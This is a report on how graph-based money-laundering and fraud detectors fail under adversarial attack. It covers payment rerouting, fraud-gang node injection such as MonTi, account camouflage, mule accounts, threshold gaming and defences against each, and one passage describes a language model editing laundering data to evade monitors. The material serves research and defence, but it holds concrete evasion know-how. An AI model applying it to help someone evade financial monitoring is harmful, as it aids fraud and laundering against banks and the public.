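The first test used artificial networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The detector checked each account for 11 patterns, such as having more than three incoming payments, lying on a cycle of two to six payments, or taking part in a scatter-gather, where one account pays several intermediaries who all pay the same final account. Multi-GIN's average PR-AUC was 99% on unaltered networks and fell to 80% after the attack redirected 10% of payments. The attacker could only replace receivers, which hardly affects the two patterns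 that concern outgoing payments. PR-AUC for the other nine fell by about 23 points on average.

PR-AUC fell most for long cycles, dropping from nearly perfect to below 60% for cycles of five and six payments. It fell much less for scatter-gather patterns. Redirecting one payment is enough to break a cycle of any length. Random rerouting lowered PR-AUC for the long cycles far less.

In these networks, 77% of accounts lie on a six-payment cycle, and Heijmans and colleagues report PR-AUC for whichever class is rarer. The figure for six-payment cycles therefore measures how well the detector identifies accounts that are not on one, which is not what a launderer would want to hide. The attack also counts errors against the original network's labels, so if a redirected payment breaks a cycle and the detector correctly reports no cycle, that counts as an error. This would be a real success for a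 launderer, since the money is still illicit, but it means the 19-point loss combines patterns the detector misread with patterns that no longer existed.

Heijmans and colleagues then tried adversarial training, training a detector on data that an attack algorithm has altered to fool it. They computed a new attack at every training step. The resulting models still had about 99% on unaltered networks and kept about 88% when a fresh attack redirected 10% of payments, which recovers roughly two-fifths of the loss. Redirecting only 0.5% of payments during training worked almost as well as redirecting 10%. Some of the remaining loss may be impossible to recover through training, because no detector can find a cycle that the attack has removed.

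### Keeping the cycle counts unchanged

An evader who fools the detector may still change the network in ways that another monitor could detect. Launderers often move money back and forth between two accounts or around a triangle of three, so a bank might well count these cycles. Heijmans and colleagues added a penalty to the attack for changing the number of either kind.

If *A* is the adjacency matrix, the diagonal of $A^c$ gives the number of routes of *c* payments that leave each account and return to it. Each cycle is counted once from each of its *c* accounts, so dividing the sum of the diagonal by *c* gives the number of cycles. This works for cycles of two or three accounts. With four payments, going back and forth twice between the same two accounts would also count as a cycle, so the penalty covers only cycles of up to three accounts. Repeated payments from one account to another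 count once. If Y sent its $9,000 back to X instead of on to Z, the example would have one two-account cycle, even though X paid Y twice.

A small penalty weight (λ = 0.05) was enough to make the attack change the cycle counts far less. Average PR-AUC under attack was 80.4% with this weight, compared with 79.5% without the penalty. Larger weights weakened the attack but barely reduced the change in cycle counts any further.

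So preserving these two totals hardly hinders the attacker, which means a bank gains little by monitoring them. Both cover the whole network, so breaking a triangle in one place and creating one in another leaves them unchanged. The penalty does not account for how many payments each account receives, how many of its counterparties are new or whether the amounts make sense. A bank that monitored any of these could still notice the attack. Heijmans and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that an attacker could add more statistics to the penalty.

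Evidence from another kind of graph suggests that launderers could also hide rerouted payments from statistical tests with little loss of effect. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) attacked a citation network under four common tests, two of which compare how many neighbours nodes have before and after. Their attacker computed four times as many edge changes as it needed, then kept those that least disturbed a given test. This reduced the measured disturbance by 64% to 100% and weakened the attack by at most two percentage points. None of the four tests reached significance until the attack had changed more than 10% of the edges. Each attack had to evade only one test, so a monitor that combined several might do better. Jo and colleagues also trained a model to score edges individually, which was harder to evade. This is a reason for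 banks to examine individual payments instead of network totals.

### IBM's laundering data

The second test moved from recognising shapes to detecting money laundering, using a benchmark that IBM researchers built. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated world of people, companies and banks, with wages, pensions and purchases. Some of its inhabitants earn money from nine kinds of crime, including smuggling and extortion, and launder it. None of the payments come from real customers, but the number of payments per account and the mix of payment types roughly match US Federal Reserve figures. The six datasets come in three sizes, each with one version containing more laundering and one containing less. The small datasets span 10 days, and the largest has 180 million payments over 97 days.

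The simulator tracks where all the money came from, so it can label payments that pass illicit money on. If a smuggler pays someone $100 and that person passes on $50 of it, both payments count as laundering. Some laundering follows one of eight set patterns, such as cycles and scatter-gathers. But in the large dataset with less laundering, 81% of illicit payments fit none of these patterns and are criminals' spending disguised as expenses such as payroll and supplies.

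### Rerouting only criminal payments

In this test, the attacker could redirect only illicit payments, and only among criminal accounts. In the small dataset with more laundering, the evaluated part had 1,611 illicit payments and 6,357 criminal accounts. That makes about 10 million possible redirections, few enough for the attacker to consider all of them at once.

The attack cut Multi-GIN's PR-AUC by up to a fifth of its original value, so a PR-AUC of 60% could fall to 48%. Redirecting 5% of the illicit payments, about 80 in this dataset, lowered PR-AUC by less than 5%.

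Heijmans and colleagues also attacked Multi-PNA, which uses the average, extremes and spread of messages instead of their sum. In another test, they let the attacker redirect any payment to any account.

| Detector and rules | Share redirected | Loss from the attack | Loss from random rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-GIN, illicit payments only | Up to 50% of illicit payments | Up to a fifth | Much smaller |
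| Multi-PNA, illicit payments only, more laundering | 50% of illicit payments | About 3% | 2% |
| Multi-PNA, illicit payments only, less laundering | 50% of illicit payments | About 24% | 4% |
| Any payment to any account | 10% of all payments | 39% to 70% | 19% to 64% |

Multi-PNA was almost unaffected on one dataset but hit harder on the other than Multi-GIN ever was, so a single robustness figure for GNNs would not mean much. The last row does not describe a realistic launderer, because ten percent of all payments is about 86,000 even in the smallest dataset, and nearly all of them belong to honest customers. Random rerouting also caused losses, which shows that much of the damage in that row comes from disruption alone.

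Adversarial training worked better here than on the artificial patterns. Heijmans and colleagues trained Multi-GIN further on attacks that redirected 20% of illicit payments. When a new attack redirected half of them, the model's performance fell only about as much as the undefended model's did under random rerouting. Its PR-AUC without an attack changed by at most 1.3 points. The size of the training attack mattered this time. On the dataset with more laundering, training against 10% rerouting worked less well than training against 20% at every level of attack. Each result comes from a single trained detector per dataset, tested only against the kind of attack it had trained on. Training against the unrestricted attacker lowered PR-AUC on unaltered data by 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four datasets, it also did worse than no defence when the attack redirected 2% of payments or fewer.

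The term "criminal account" is also broad, covering any account that sends or receives at least one illicit payment. Because IBM's labels trace illicit money through later payments, this can include an employee who gets wages from a criminal's company. The dataset's 5,177 illicit payments, each with a sender and a receiver, are spread over 6,357 accounts, so the average criminal account appears in fewer than two. The pool also combines the accounts of every criminal in the simulation. A gang following the computed plan might therefore send its money to another gang or to an ordinary employee, although Heijmans and colleagues describe these as accounts that the attacker controls.

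### Full knowledge and synthetic data

The attacker in these tests has full knowledge of the detector and the data, and uses everything that happens later in the test period to choose where to redirect an early payment. A real launderer has to redirect each payment without seeing later ones.

A test by Chen and colleagues suggests that launderers can weaken a detector without knowing its weights. The researchers had a language model edit the laundering in IBM's data by inserting intermediaries, merging or splitting accounts, and adjusting amounts and times. Without feedback from any detector, these edits lowered Multi-GIN's average precision from 0.638 to 0.538. It fell to 0.512 when the language model first learned from the scores of a monitoring GNN, and to 0.430 when the monitor was tree-based, even though that monitor worked quite differently from Multi-GIN. Edits made without feedback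 raised XGBoost's average precision from 0.376 to 0.401, but guided edits lowered it to 0.328.

These losses are not directly comparable with those from rerouting because Chen and colleagues allowed more kinds of change and were building a harder benchmark rather than attacking one finished detector. They also gave the language model generous feedback by reporting, after every edit, how much the monitor's F1, ROC-AUC and average precision had changed. Calculating these metrics requires knowing which payments are illicit.

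It is uncertain how far these figures carry over to a bank. Chen and colleagues ran the same Multi-GIN design on four synthetic benchmarks, and its average precision was 0.99 on one, 0.69 on another, 0.64 on IBM's and 0.29 on their own. They attribute high scores partly to laundering that follows fixed templates, which a detector can learn to recognise. Altman and colleagues warn that performance on their data may not carry over exactly to real data. The problems that practitioners describe in *AMLgentex* (2025) include unreliable labels and criminals who change strategy, and IBM's simulation has neither.

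The detector in the rerouting study also uses payments from every bank, which no single bank can see. Altman and colleagues found that detectors generally scored higher when banks pooled their payments into one graph. If the graph covered only one bank, a launderer could redirect a payment to an account at another bank, and the rest of the trail would be missing from the graph. The rerouting study does not cover this form of evasion, which requires no computation.

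### Whether the money still arrives

The attack changes who receives each payment but not the amount, so it can produce payments that the accounts couldn't make. In the example, Y receives $9,400 from X and passes on $9,000 to Z. If X redirects the $4,000 morning payment to Z, Y receives only $5,400 but still pays out $9,000, and Z collects $13,000 even though X sent only $9,400. This is possible only if Y had at least $3,600 of its own.

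The incidence matrix makes such errors easy to find. Multiplying each entry in an account's row by the amount of that payment and adding up the results gives the change in the account's balance. For Y this is +$400 before the attack and −$3,600 after it. A plan that the accounts can support has to satisfy

$$b_v + \sum_{j:\, t_j \le t} B_{vj}\, a_j \ \ge\ 0 \qquad \text{for every account } v \text{ and time } t$$

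where $b_v$ is the opening balance of account *v*, and payment *j* moves the amount $a_j$ at time $t_j$. A second condition is that the criminal's chosen destination ends up with enough money. If Y sent its $9,000 back to X, for instance, every balance would stay positive, but Z would get nothing.

Heijmans and colleagues impose neither condition and did not test how much of the damage would remain if both applied. The damage would probably be smaller, because payments could no longer be changed independently. If Y loses an incoming payment, it has to receive another or pay out less. This limit isn't absolute, because some accounts hold money of their own and criminals can settle up later in cash. Chen and colleagues were stricter than Heijmans and colleagues, requiring edits to keep amounts non-negative and times in a consistent order, but these rules still don't ensure that each account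 can afford its payments.

The GNN may not detect impossible flows. *Efficient Densest Flow Queries in Transaction Flow Networks (Complete Version)* (2026) argues that classifiers that score single accounts or payments, including GNNs, do not model how money moves in time order from many sources to many destinations. If so, a detector that tracked this movement would be a useful second check.

*An Interpretable Approach to Money Laundering Detection in Transaction Graphs* (Climaco, 2026) describes a simple detection method that needs no training. It looks for accounts that receive money and soon pass on a similar amount of the same asset. Two amounts are similar if their difference is a small enough fraction of the larger amount. Each incoming payment can pair with only one outgoing payment, and an algorithm finds the largest possible set of pairs. Climaco applied the method to payments on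 the Ethereum blockchain around one address under US sanctions and found 283 such accounts. They and their counterparties formed a network of 1,690 addresses that moved more than $260 million in matched payments over eight months. The network included five more sanctioned addresses, but this is less striking than it would be in a search of all Ethereum, because the search started from a sanctioned address.

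An evader can get past this check while keeping each account's incoming and outgoing money in balance. Y's outgoing $9,000 differs from each of its incoming payments by at least 40%, so a strict threshold would not pair it with any of them, although Y passed on nearly all the money. Tariq and Hassani (2026) avoid this weakness in *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* by measuring how much money travels onward over up to five steps, with the option of following payments only in time order. They also group accounts by the strength of the links between them. A link's strength is the payment's share of the sender's total outgoing money plus its share of the receiver's total incoming money. Routing funds through a busy intermediary reduces only one of those shares.

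Tariq and Hassani's features, combined with a standard classifier, reached an F1 of 78.9% on the version of IBM's small dataset that has more laundering, against 68.2% for the best Multi-GNN detector. Most of that lead came without tracing the flow of money, since a version with the basic payment data and features of each account's surroundings already reached 76.9%. Adding all the other features, including money flow, raised it to 78.8%. They did not test the detector against an attacker.

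Money flow detectors can miss suspicious transfers that take routes of different lengths at the same time. *Topology-Agnostic Detection of Temporal Money Laundering Flows in Billion-Scale Transactions* (2023) shows two real cases of this. An earlier detector, FlowScope, searches for routes of one length at a time, so it would have split each case into smaller flows. In the first case, none of those flows was large enough to flag. In the second, one of the three was too small, so two suspicious accounts would have gone undetected. Every payment in both cases had actually gone through, so the accounts had enough money to make it.

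## Adding accounts and colluding in groups

The launderers in the rerouting study could use only accounts they already controlled. Real offenders can open more, which is often easier than changing existing links. For example, a restaurant owner can't delete honest complaints but can buy twenty more fake reviews the same day. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds nodes to the graph and chooses their features and edges, but leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), which uses language models to write the new nodes' text, sets a typical budget by limiting the number of new nodes and the number of edges each can have.

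An evader can often connect new nodes to existing ones without anyone else's cooperation. Anyone can review a product that honest customers have reviewed, or send a few dollars to a charity, and either act creates an edge to an honest party.

### How four new reviews can hide an old one

Suppose a detector gives every review a number *x* between 0 (ordinary) and 1 (suspicious), based only on the review's own features. It then averages that number with the mean of the review's *n* neighbours:

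$$s_v = \frac{1}{2}\,x_v + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u$$

A real GNN has trained weights and works with many features at once, but the averaging has the same effect. Suppose a fake review has *x* = 0.8 and four neighbours at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The neighbours' mean is 0.65 and the review's score is 0.725, above the alert threshold of 0.6. The fraudster then posts four bland reviews with *x* = 0.1, each linked to the fake one. The mean falls to 0.375 and the score to 0.588, so the unchanged fake review no longer triggers an alert.

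If the fake review had forty old neighbours with the same mean of 0.65, the fraudster would need 34 bland reviews. Nodes with few neighbours therefore take fewer new reviews to hide. A group can also share new reviews, since the same four can lower the scores of several fake reviews when linked to all of them.

### Camouflage in features and in connections

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, distinguish two kinds of camouflage. In feature camouflage, fraudsters make their data look ordinary, for example by adding special characters to a fake review or generating its text with a language model. In relation camouflage, they connect to many honest nodes.

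Dou and colleagues draw their evidence from Yelp reviews. When a fraudulent review is linked to another review by the same user, the other one is also fraudulent 90% of the time. For links between reviews that give the same product the same star rating, the figure is 5%. They take low figures like this as a sign of successful camouflage, but the cause may simply be that only 14.5% of the reviews are fraudulent, so most linked reviews would be honest even if no fraudster tried to hide. The labels come from Yelp's own filter, so any fake review that gets past it counts as honest.

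The detector CARE-GNN filters out dissimilar neighbours before averaging. A small classifier uses each node's own features to estimate how likely the node is to be fraudulent, and the detector ranks the node's neighbours by how close their estimates are to the node's. It keeps a set share of the closest neighbours, with a separate share for each type of connection. During training, each share moves up or down in steps of 0.02, depending on whether the selected neighbours have become more similar, until it settles.

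If CARE-GNN's filter keeps half of a node's neighbours, it defeats the attack in the example. It keeps the four old neighbours and drops the four new ones, which restores the score to 0.725. But if the fraudster posts twelve bland reviews, the node has sixteen neighbours and the filter keeps eight. Only four of them are old, so the other four must be new, and the score is 0.588 again. The filter triples the number of reviews the attack needs but doesn't stop it.

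*Pick and Choose* (Liu, Ao and colleagues, 2021) introduces PC-GNN, which filters by a maximum distance instead of a fixed share. With a maximum of 0.5, it would reject any number of reviews at *x* = 0.1, because each is 0.7 away from the fake one. The fraudster would have to make the new reviews look somewhat suspicious. At *x* = 0.35 they pass the filter, and 25 of them bring the score just under 0.6. PC-GNN also addresses the opposite problem, that fraudsters avoid dealing with each other so that investigators won't catch them together. During training, it adds links between similar but unconnected fraudulent nodes, though it can do this only for nodes that have labels.

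*Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced GAGA, a detector that keeps every neighbour. It averages known frauds, known honest nodes and unlabelled nodes separately, and a trained model sets the weight of each average. Suppose the neighbours at 0.9 and 0.8 are known frauds, the one at 0.2 is known to be honest and the one at 0.7 is unlabelled. Four new reviews at 0.1 would cut the unlabelled average from 0.7 to 0.22 but leave the other two at 0.85 and 0.2.

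This protection depends on labelled neighbours. Wang and colleagues note that when a node has very few, the method reduces to ordinary averaging. This shortage may be common for recent fraud, since *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports that reliable labels take weeks to months to arrive.

### MonTi: planning for a whole gang

None of these designs had faced an attack computed for a group until Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, tested them with a method called MonTi. They built three settings:

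- **News.** The nodes are articles, with a link between two articles if several of the same people tweeted both. A gang is a set of fake articles that one user tweeted.
- **Reviews.** The nodes are Yelp reviews. A gang is a set of fake reviews by one user, or of one product in one month.
- **Insurance.** The nodes are medical insurance claims from an unnamed company, whose experts defined the links and grouped the fraudulent claims.

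In this black-box setting, the attacker cannot query the detector but has the whole graph, some of the labels and a surrogate model. In the main test, the surrogate is a plain graph convolutional network, and the detectors under attack are CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA.

Earlier methods usually add nodes one at a time, give each the same number of edges and choose its features before its edges. MonTi plans the features and edges of all new nodes together. It first selects up to 128 existing nodes within two steps of the gang as possible contacts. A transformer then processes the gang, the contacts and the still-blank new nodes at once. MonTi uses the output to generate every new node's features and score every possible new edge. Each new node gets one edge to a gang member, and the rest of the edge budget goes to the highest-scoring pairs, which may include pairs of new nodes. One new node may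 therefore get many edges and another only a few. Training rewards MonTi for lowering the surrogate's fraud score for each gang member, but only until the surrogate classifies that member as honest.

| | News | Reviews | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gang size | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Average number of new nodes | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| Average number of new edges | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |
| Fraud missed by CARE-GNN | 48% → 88% | 30% → 56% | 16% → 19% |
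| Fraud missed by PC-GNN | 56% → 89% | 59% → 94% | 16% → 20% |
| Fraud missed by GAGA | 22% → 41% | 28% → 30% | 16% → 27% |

Both detectors missed much of the fraud even before the attack. CARE-GNN missed nearly half of the gangs' fake articles, and PC-GNN missed 59% of the fake reviews. PC-GNN was already a poor detector, and the attack cut the share of fake reviews it caught from 41% to 6%. Each detector assigned each node to the more likely class, and Choi and colleagues do not report how many honest nodes the detectors flagged at that setting. A lower threshold for flagging fraud might have caught some of what they missed.

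Designs meant to resist camouflage did not always outperform plain GNNs on clean data. Dou and colleagues reported a ROC-AUC of 76% for CARE-GNN on Yelp reviews, against at most 56% for plain GNNs. When Choi and colleagues merged the types of connection into one, which removes part of CARE-GNN's advantage, CARE-GNN scored 82% and a plain GNN scored 85%. On the news data, the best plain GNN reached 95%, compared with 86% for CARE-GNN, 78% for PC-GNN and 96% for GAGA, the only camouflage-resistant design to match it.

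The specialised designs did better on the insurance data. When the surrogate and detector were of the same type, MonTi raised one plain GNN's miss rate from 17% to 100%, but CARE-GNN's only from 16% to 27%. Choi and colleagues attribute the smaller effects on this dataset to its sparser graph, smaller gangs and discrete features, which leave an attacker less room to adjust. The edge budget was also only about 7 edges per new node, compared with 45 for news and 83 for reviews.

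A surrogate of the same type as the detector sometimes made the attack weaker. On the review data, MonTi raised CARE-GNN's miss rate to 32% with another CARE-GNN as the surrogate, but to 56% with the plain network. One possible reason is that the filter's keep-or-drop decisions, like the steps in a random forest's score, provide little gradient to guide the attack's search. If so, some of CARE-GNN's apparent resistance comes from the difficulty of searching for attacks on it. GAGA showed the reverse pattern, with a miss rate of 38% when the surrogate was another GAGA and 30% when it was the plain network.

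### Why larger groups do more damage

Much of the damage to CARE-GNN on the news data needed little skill. When Choi and colleagues replaced MonTi's computed features with ones copied from randomly chosen real articles, CARE-GNN missed 78% of the fraud, up from 48% without an attack. With random edges and computed features, it missed 80%. GAGA missed only 26% with copied features, but 39% with random edges and computed features. Planning the features therefore mattered most against GAGA, the strongest detector.

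They also divided the gangs in the news data by the number of articles in the gang and its immediate neighbourhood:

| Gang plus direct neighbours | Missed by CARE-GNN | Missed by GAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 48% → 59% | 16% → 28% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 51% → 83% | 12% → 28% |
| More than 1,000 | 55% → 99% | 29% → 56% |

Choi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way CARE-GNN and PC-GNN filter camouflage one node at a time. Such a filter checks whether each neighbour resembles the node it is scoring, but not whether thirty of the neighbours appeared in the same week or have the same contacts. In the worked example, the filter failed because of the number of new reviews, none of which exposed the fraudster on its own.

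However, larger gangs also had larger budgets. The number of new nodes was 5% of the neighbourhood, up to a cap, so the smallest gangs got one new node each and the largest got at least 50. This is reasonable if large gangs have more resources, but the comparison doesn't show whether a large gang with only one new node would do any better than a small one. The measure of gang size also counts honest neighbours, so a few widely shared fake articles could qualify as a large gang.

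The planned edges may also be impossible to create. A new Yelp review links to every other review of the same product from the same month, but MonTi picks edges one by one, as if the fraudster could choose among those reviews. For a new article in the news data to have 45 edges, several people who had tweeted each of the 45 other articles would also have to tweet the new one. Choi and colleagues do not require the new edges to result from such behaviour, and the attack would probably be weaker if they did.

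But an attack like this would be hard to notice from its side effects. The error rate on nodes outside the gang barely changed, going from 18.7% to 18.6% for CARE-GNN on the news data. Choi and colleagues suggest that detectors should examine how a node's neighbourhood divides into groups, and that training on generated attacks might help, but they tested neither. Fifty new nodes with dozens of edges each might also form the kind of dense block that FRAUDAR looks for.

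Groups that make no effort to hide give a detector more evidence. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added rings of colluding accounts to simulated payments. A detector based on single payments found 30 of the 39 ring payments in the test data, and adding graph features raised this to all 39. Recall on the other fraud fell from 89.2% to 88.4%. But payments from the same ring could appear in both the training and test data, which makes the rings easier to recognise than new ones would be.

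### Newer attacks and a defence against newcomers

Several attacks since MonTi try to make injection harder to notice or easier to carry out. *JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker to produce nodes that match the original graph both individually and in their overall structure. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) links every new node to its target first and learns where any further edges should go. *PEANUT* (2026) needs neither a surrogate nor training, but the attacker must see the vectors that the detector computes for each node. A bank or platform would have no reason to show these vectors to customers. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) covers one black-box injection attack on detectors of fake social media accounts, and reports that small, realistic changes to an account's details can also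 cause a large drop in performance.

*Feature-Context Consistency* (Bayram and Cordy, 2026) presents a defence that aims to detect the new nodes themselves. It assumes that people who deal with each other come to have related features, and that a newly created account lacks such a history. The detector learns from accounts that nobody has reported, without any fraud labels. It then measures how much better an account fits the model when the model also uses the average features of the account's neighbours. On a graph of 153,000 Ethereum wallets, a typical honest wallet scored 1,046 on this measure and an injected one scored 28.

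Bayram and Cordy set the threshold to flag 5% of honest accounts and tried four attacks. Two gave the new node a neighbourhood of random noise, which is an easy case because no real neighbourhood looks like that. In the third, the new node joined a clique of 50 decoy accounts with nearly honest features. In a version where the clique grew over time, the detector flagged every attacker once the clique had been growing for a while. The fourth attack linked the new node to the ten best-connected honest accounts, and the detector caught 97% of the attackers among Ethereum wallets and 88% among Reddit users.

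The defence weakens as the attacker's connections become more genuine. Bayram and Cordy gradually mixed more convincing neighbourhood data into the attack, and detection fell below 50% once it made up about 56% of the mix for Ethereum and 58% for Reddit. Undetected fraud in the training data also reduced detection, from 97% to 39% for the fourth attack on Ethereum when 10% of the supposedly honest wallets were fraudulent. The defence could also mistake honest newcomers for attackers, because they too lack a history and the training accounts had all existed long enough for someone to report them.

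These results don't show whether the method would stop MonTi, which adds new nodes to protect older ones. A platform could remove the nodes that the method flags and then score the rest, but this defence is harder when the new nodes link to real members of the graph, as MonTi's do.

### What a new account costs

Injection experiments count each new node as one unit of budget, whether it stands for a review or a bank account, although the real costs are very different. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, reports what vendors charge for phone verification of a fake account. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and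 to photo ID requirements.

At these prices, 25 new accounts would cost about $6.50 in the US and $123 in Japan. That is enough to post MonTi's average number of new reviews, with one review per account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90%. Even at a 21% success rate with no refunds, the 25 US accounts would cost about $31. Phone verification alone therefore does little to stop people from selling fake reviews.

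The price is for an account with no history. If a detector gave little weight to accounts less than six months old, the fraudster would have to create accounts at least six months in advance and keep them active without getting caught. The fraudster would also be slower to respond to a change in the detector, since a new plan might need accounts they had not prepared.

Bank accounts are harder to mass-produce because banks check identities. Launderers can get around this by recruiting money mules, who receive illicit funds in their own accounts and pass them on. The mule's identity documents are real, so the check succeeds. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that mule accounts often look like legitimate customers' accounts at opening and in their early activity. Bayram and Cordy's method relies on fraudsters lacking genuine connections, but an account that someone used normally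 for years before becoming a mule would have them.

Once the illicit money starts moving, mules are easier to find. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, trained a GNN on five years of Indian retail banking data with 400 million transactions. Of the 94,063 labeled accounts, 2.6% belonged to confirmed mules. Using only records from before each account was flagged, the GNN found nine in ten mules in the test data, with a precision of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It found 115 more mules than the best tree-based detector.

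Precision would be lower where mules are rarer. If one account in a thousand belonged to a mule, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 15%. The mules in these records were also not reacting to this detector. A gang that knew about it could spread its transfers over more accounts, as MonTi does with its new nodes, but it would have to find and pay each extra mule, who might talk to the police.

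## How launderers and fraudsters adapt, and what AI adds

A gang will pay for extra mules only if the lower risk of detection is worth more than the mules cost. Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies this kind of choice. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game with two moves. An institution publishes a classifier, and the people it will classify then decide whether to change their behaviour. In the paper's example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well and starts admitting pupils on that basis, so parents buy books that nobody reads.

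### When a change pays

In this game, a person with features *x* moves to

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\ \big[f(y) - c(x, y)\big]$$

where $f(y)$ is 1 if the classifier accepts someone with features *y* and −1 if it rejects them, and $c(x, y)$ is the cost of changing from *x* to *y*. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person finds the cheapest change that leads to acceptance and makes it if it costs less than 2.

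A launderer faces the same choice with money and probabilities. Changing from *x* to *y* pays if

$$c(x, y) < \big(p(x) - p(y)\big)\, V$$

where *p* is the chance of detection and *V* is what detection would cost the launderer. Suppose someone wants to move $90,000 and would lose all of it if the bank noticed:

| | Cost of the change | Chance of detection | Expected loss to detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
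| No change | $0 | 30% | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Modest change | $5,000 | 12% | $10,800 | $15,800 |
| Elaborate change | $14,000 | 8% | $7,200 | $21,200 |

The modest change is best here because the elaborate one would save another $3,600 in expected losses but cost another $9,000. If the launderer also fears prison and puts the harm from detection at $300,000, the totals become $90,000, $41,000 and $38,000, and the elaborate change is best. Harsher penalties may therefore lead those who still launder money to put more effort into evasion.

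When a detector uses a threshold, only some people have a reason to change their scores. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) assumes that the difficulty of changing a score depends on how far it has to shift. Suppose a bank flags scores of 60 or more, and launderers are willing to lower their scores by up to 10 points. Those who would have scored between 60 and 70 move to just below 60. The rest keep their scores, because they are either already below 60 or too far above it. As a result, there are more scores just below the threshold, and fewer just above it, than there would otherwise be.

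The bank could respond by lowering its threshold to 50. Launderers who would have scored 60 or more could no longer get below it, so the bank would catch everyone it originally wanted to catch. But it would also flag honest customers with scores between 50 and 60 unless they adjusted their behaviour too. Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone responds to the classifier, which makes sense for school admissions. Most bank customers never think about their risk score, so the lower threshold would mainly produce more false alerts.

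Hardt and colleagues show that an institution can efficiently compute a nearly optimal classifier when the cost of a change has a simple form, such as the price of buying extra books. For general costs, even approximating the optimal classifier well is NP-hard. They tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only slightly and the assumed costs were partly wrong. Graphs add a further difficulty because, as *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) notes, strategic people can also exploit the influence of neighbours on a node's classification.

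### What secrecy is worth

The theory assumes that people know the classifier, but banks keep their alert rules confidential. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people have to guess the rule from other people's outcomes. It defines the "price of opacity" as the institution's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule.

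If a lender keeps its rule secret, it can lose many good applicants who guess the rule slightly wrong. Suppose the lender wants to accept applicants with a true score of at least 50. It knows that applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points, so it requires 60. If applicants know this, everyone between 50 and 60 moves up to 60 and gets the loan. If they think the requirement is 59, they stop at 59, and this one-point error makes the lender reject them all. Ghalme and colleagues found on a large dataset of loan requests that the price of opacity (the added error from keeping the rule secret) can be high, and that secrecy does the most harm to applicants with few social connections.

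Keeping the threshold secret probably works better for a bank looking for launderers than it did for the lender. If launderers think the threshold is 61 when it is 60, and aim just below 61, the bank catches them. Such mistakes hurt the lender, but they help the bank because the people who misjudge the rule are mostly the ones it wants to stop. A cautious launderer can leave a margin for error, but then has to change their behavior more.

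The advantage of secrecy lasts only until outsiders learn how the detector works. Hardt and colleagues warn that "secrecy is not a robust solution", since information can leak and outsiders can learn from outcomes. Ghalme and colleagues mention a crowdsourced effort in Germany to reverse-engineer the credit-scoring company SCHUFA's secret formula from data the public donated. Bank employees are another source of leaks, and some have helped criminals launder money.

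### Testing whether a threshold has leaked

If launderers know a secret threshold, they should leave the pattern that the theory predicts. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, look for it in payment amounts. "Smurfing" means splitting a large payment into smaller ones that stay below an alert threshold. Their test compares the actual distribution of payments with an estimate of what it would look like if nobody adapted. Jensen and colleagues describe the steps in a 2023 preprint of the same work:

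1. Take the logarithm of every payment and sort the payments into bins, with the threshold at the edge of a bin.
2. Leave out the bins around the threshold and fit a smooth curve, a polynomial, to the share of payments in each remaining bin.
3. Use the curve to predict the shares in the bins left out.
4. Add the excess of payments below the threshold to the shortage above it.

In symbols, the result is

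$$\zeta = \sum_{i\ \text{below}} (n_i - \hat{n}_i) + \sum_{i\ \text{above}} (\hat{n}_i - n_i)$$

where $n_i$ is the actual share of payments in bin *i* and $\hat{n}_i$ is the predicted share. Suppose the curve predicts 7.5% of payments in the bin below the threshold and 6.7% in the two bins above it, but the actual shares are 8.3% and 6.3%. The excess is 0.8 points and the shortage 0.4, so ζ is 1.2%. To allow for chance, the test recalculates ζ on 10,000 random resamples of the payments. It reports smurfing if at least 95% of the results are above zero.

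Jensen and colleagues first tried this on simulated payments. When they split 0.5% of payments, the test detected the splitting in both datasets, however many bins above the threshold they left out. In the smaller dataset of 50,000 payments, they replaced 249 payments with 534 smaller ones. When they split only 0.1%, the test missed it in the smaller dataset and detected it in two of three versions in the larger dataset of 250,000 payments.

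They then applied the test to two types of payment from 2019 at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, and found no evidence of smurfing. The bank later abolished one of the thresholds, which allowed a second check. If launderers had been staying below that threshold, the distribution of payments should have changed afterwards. They compared the last month under the threshold with the same period a year later and found no significant difference.

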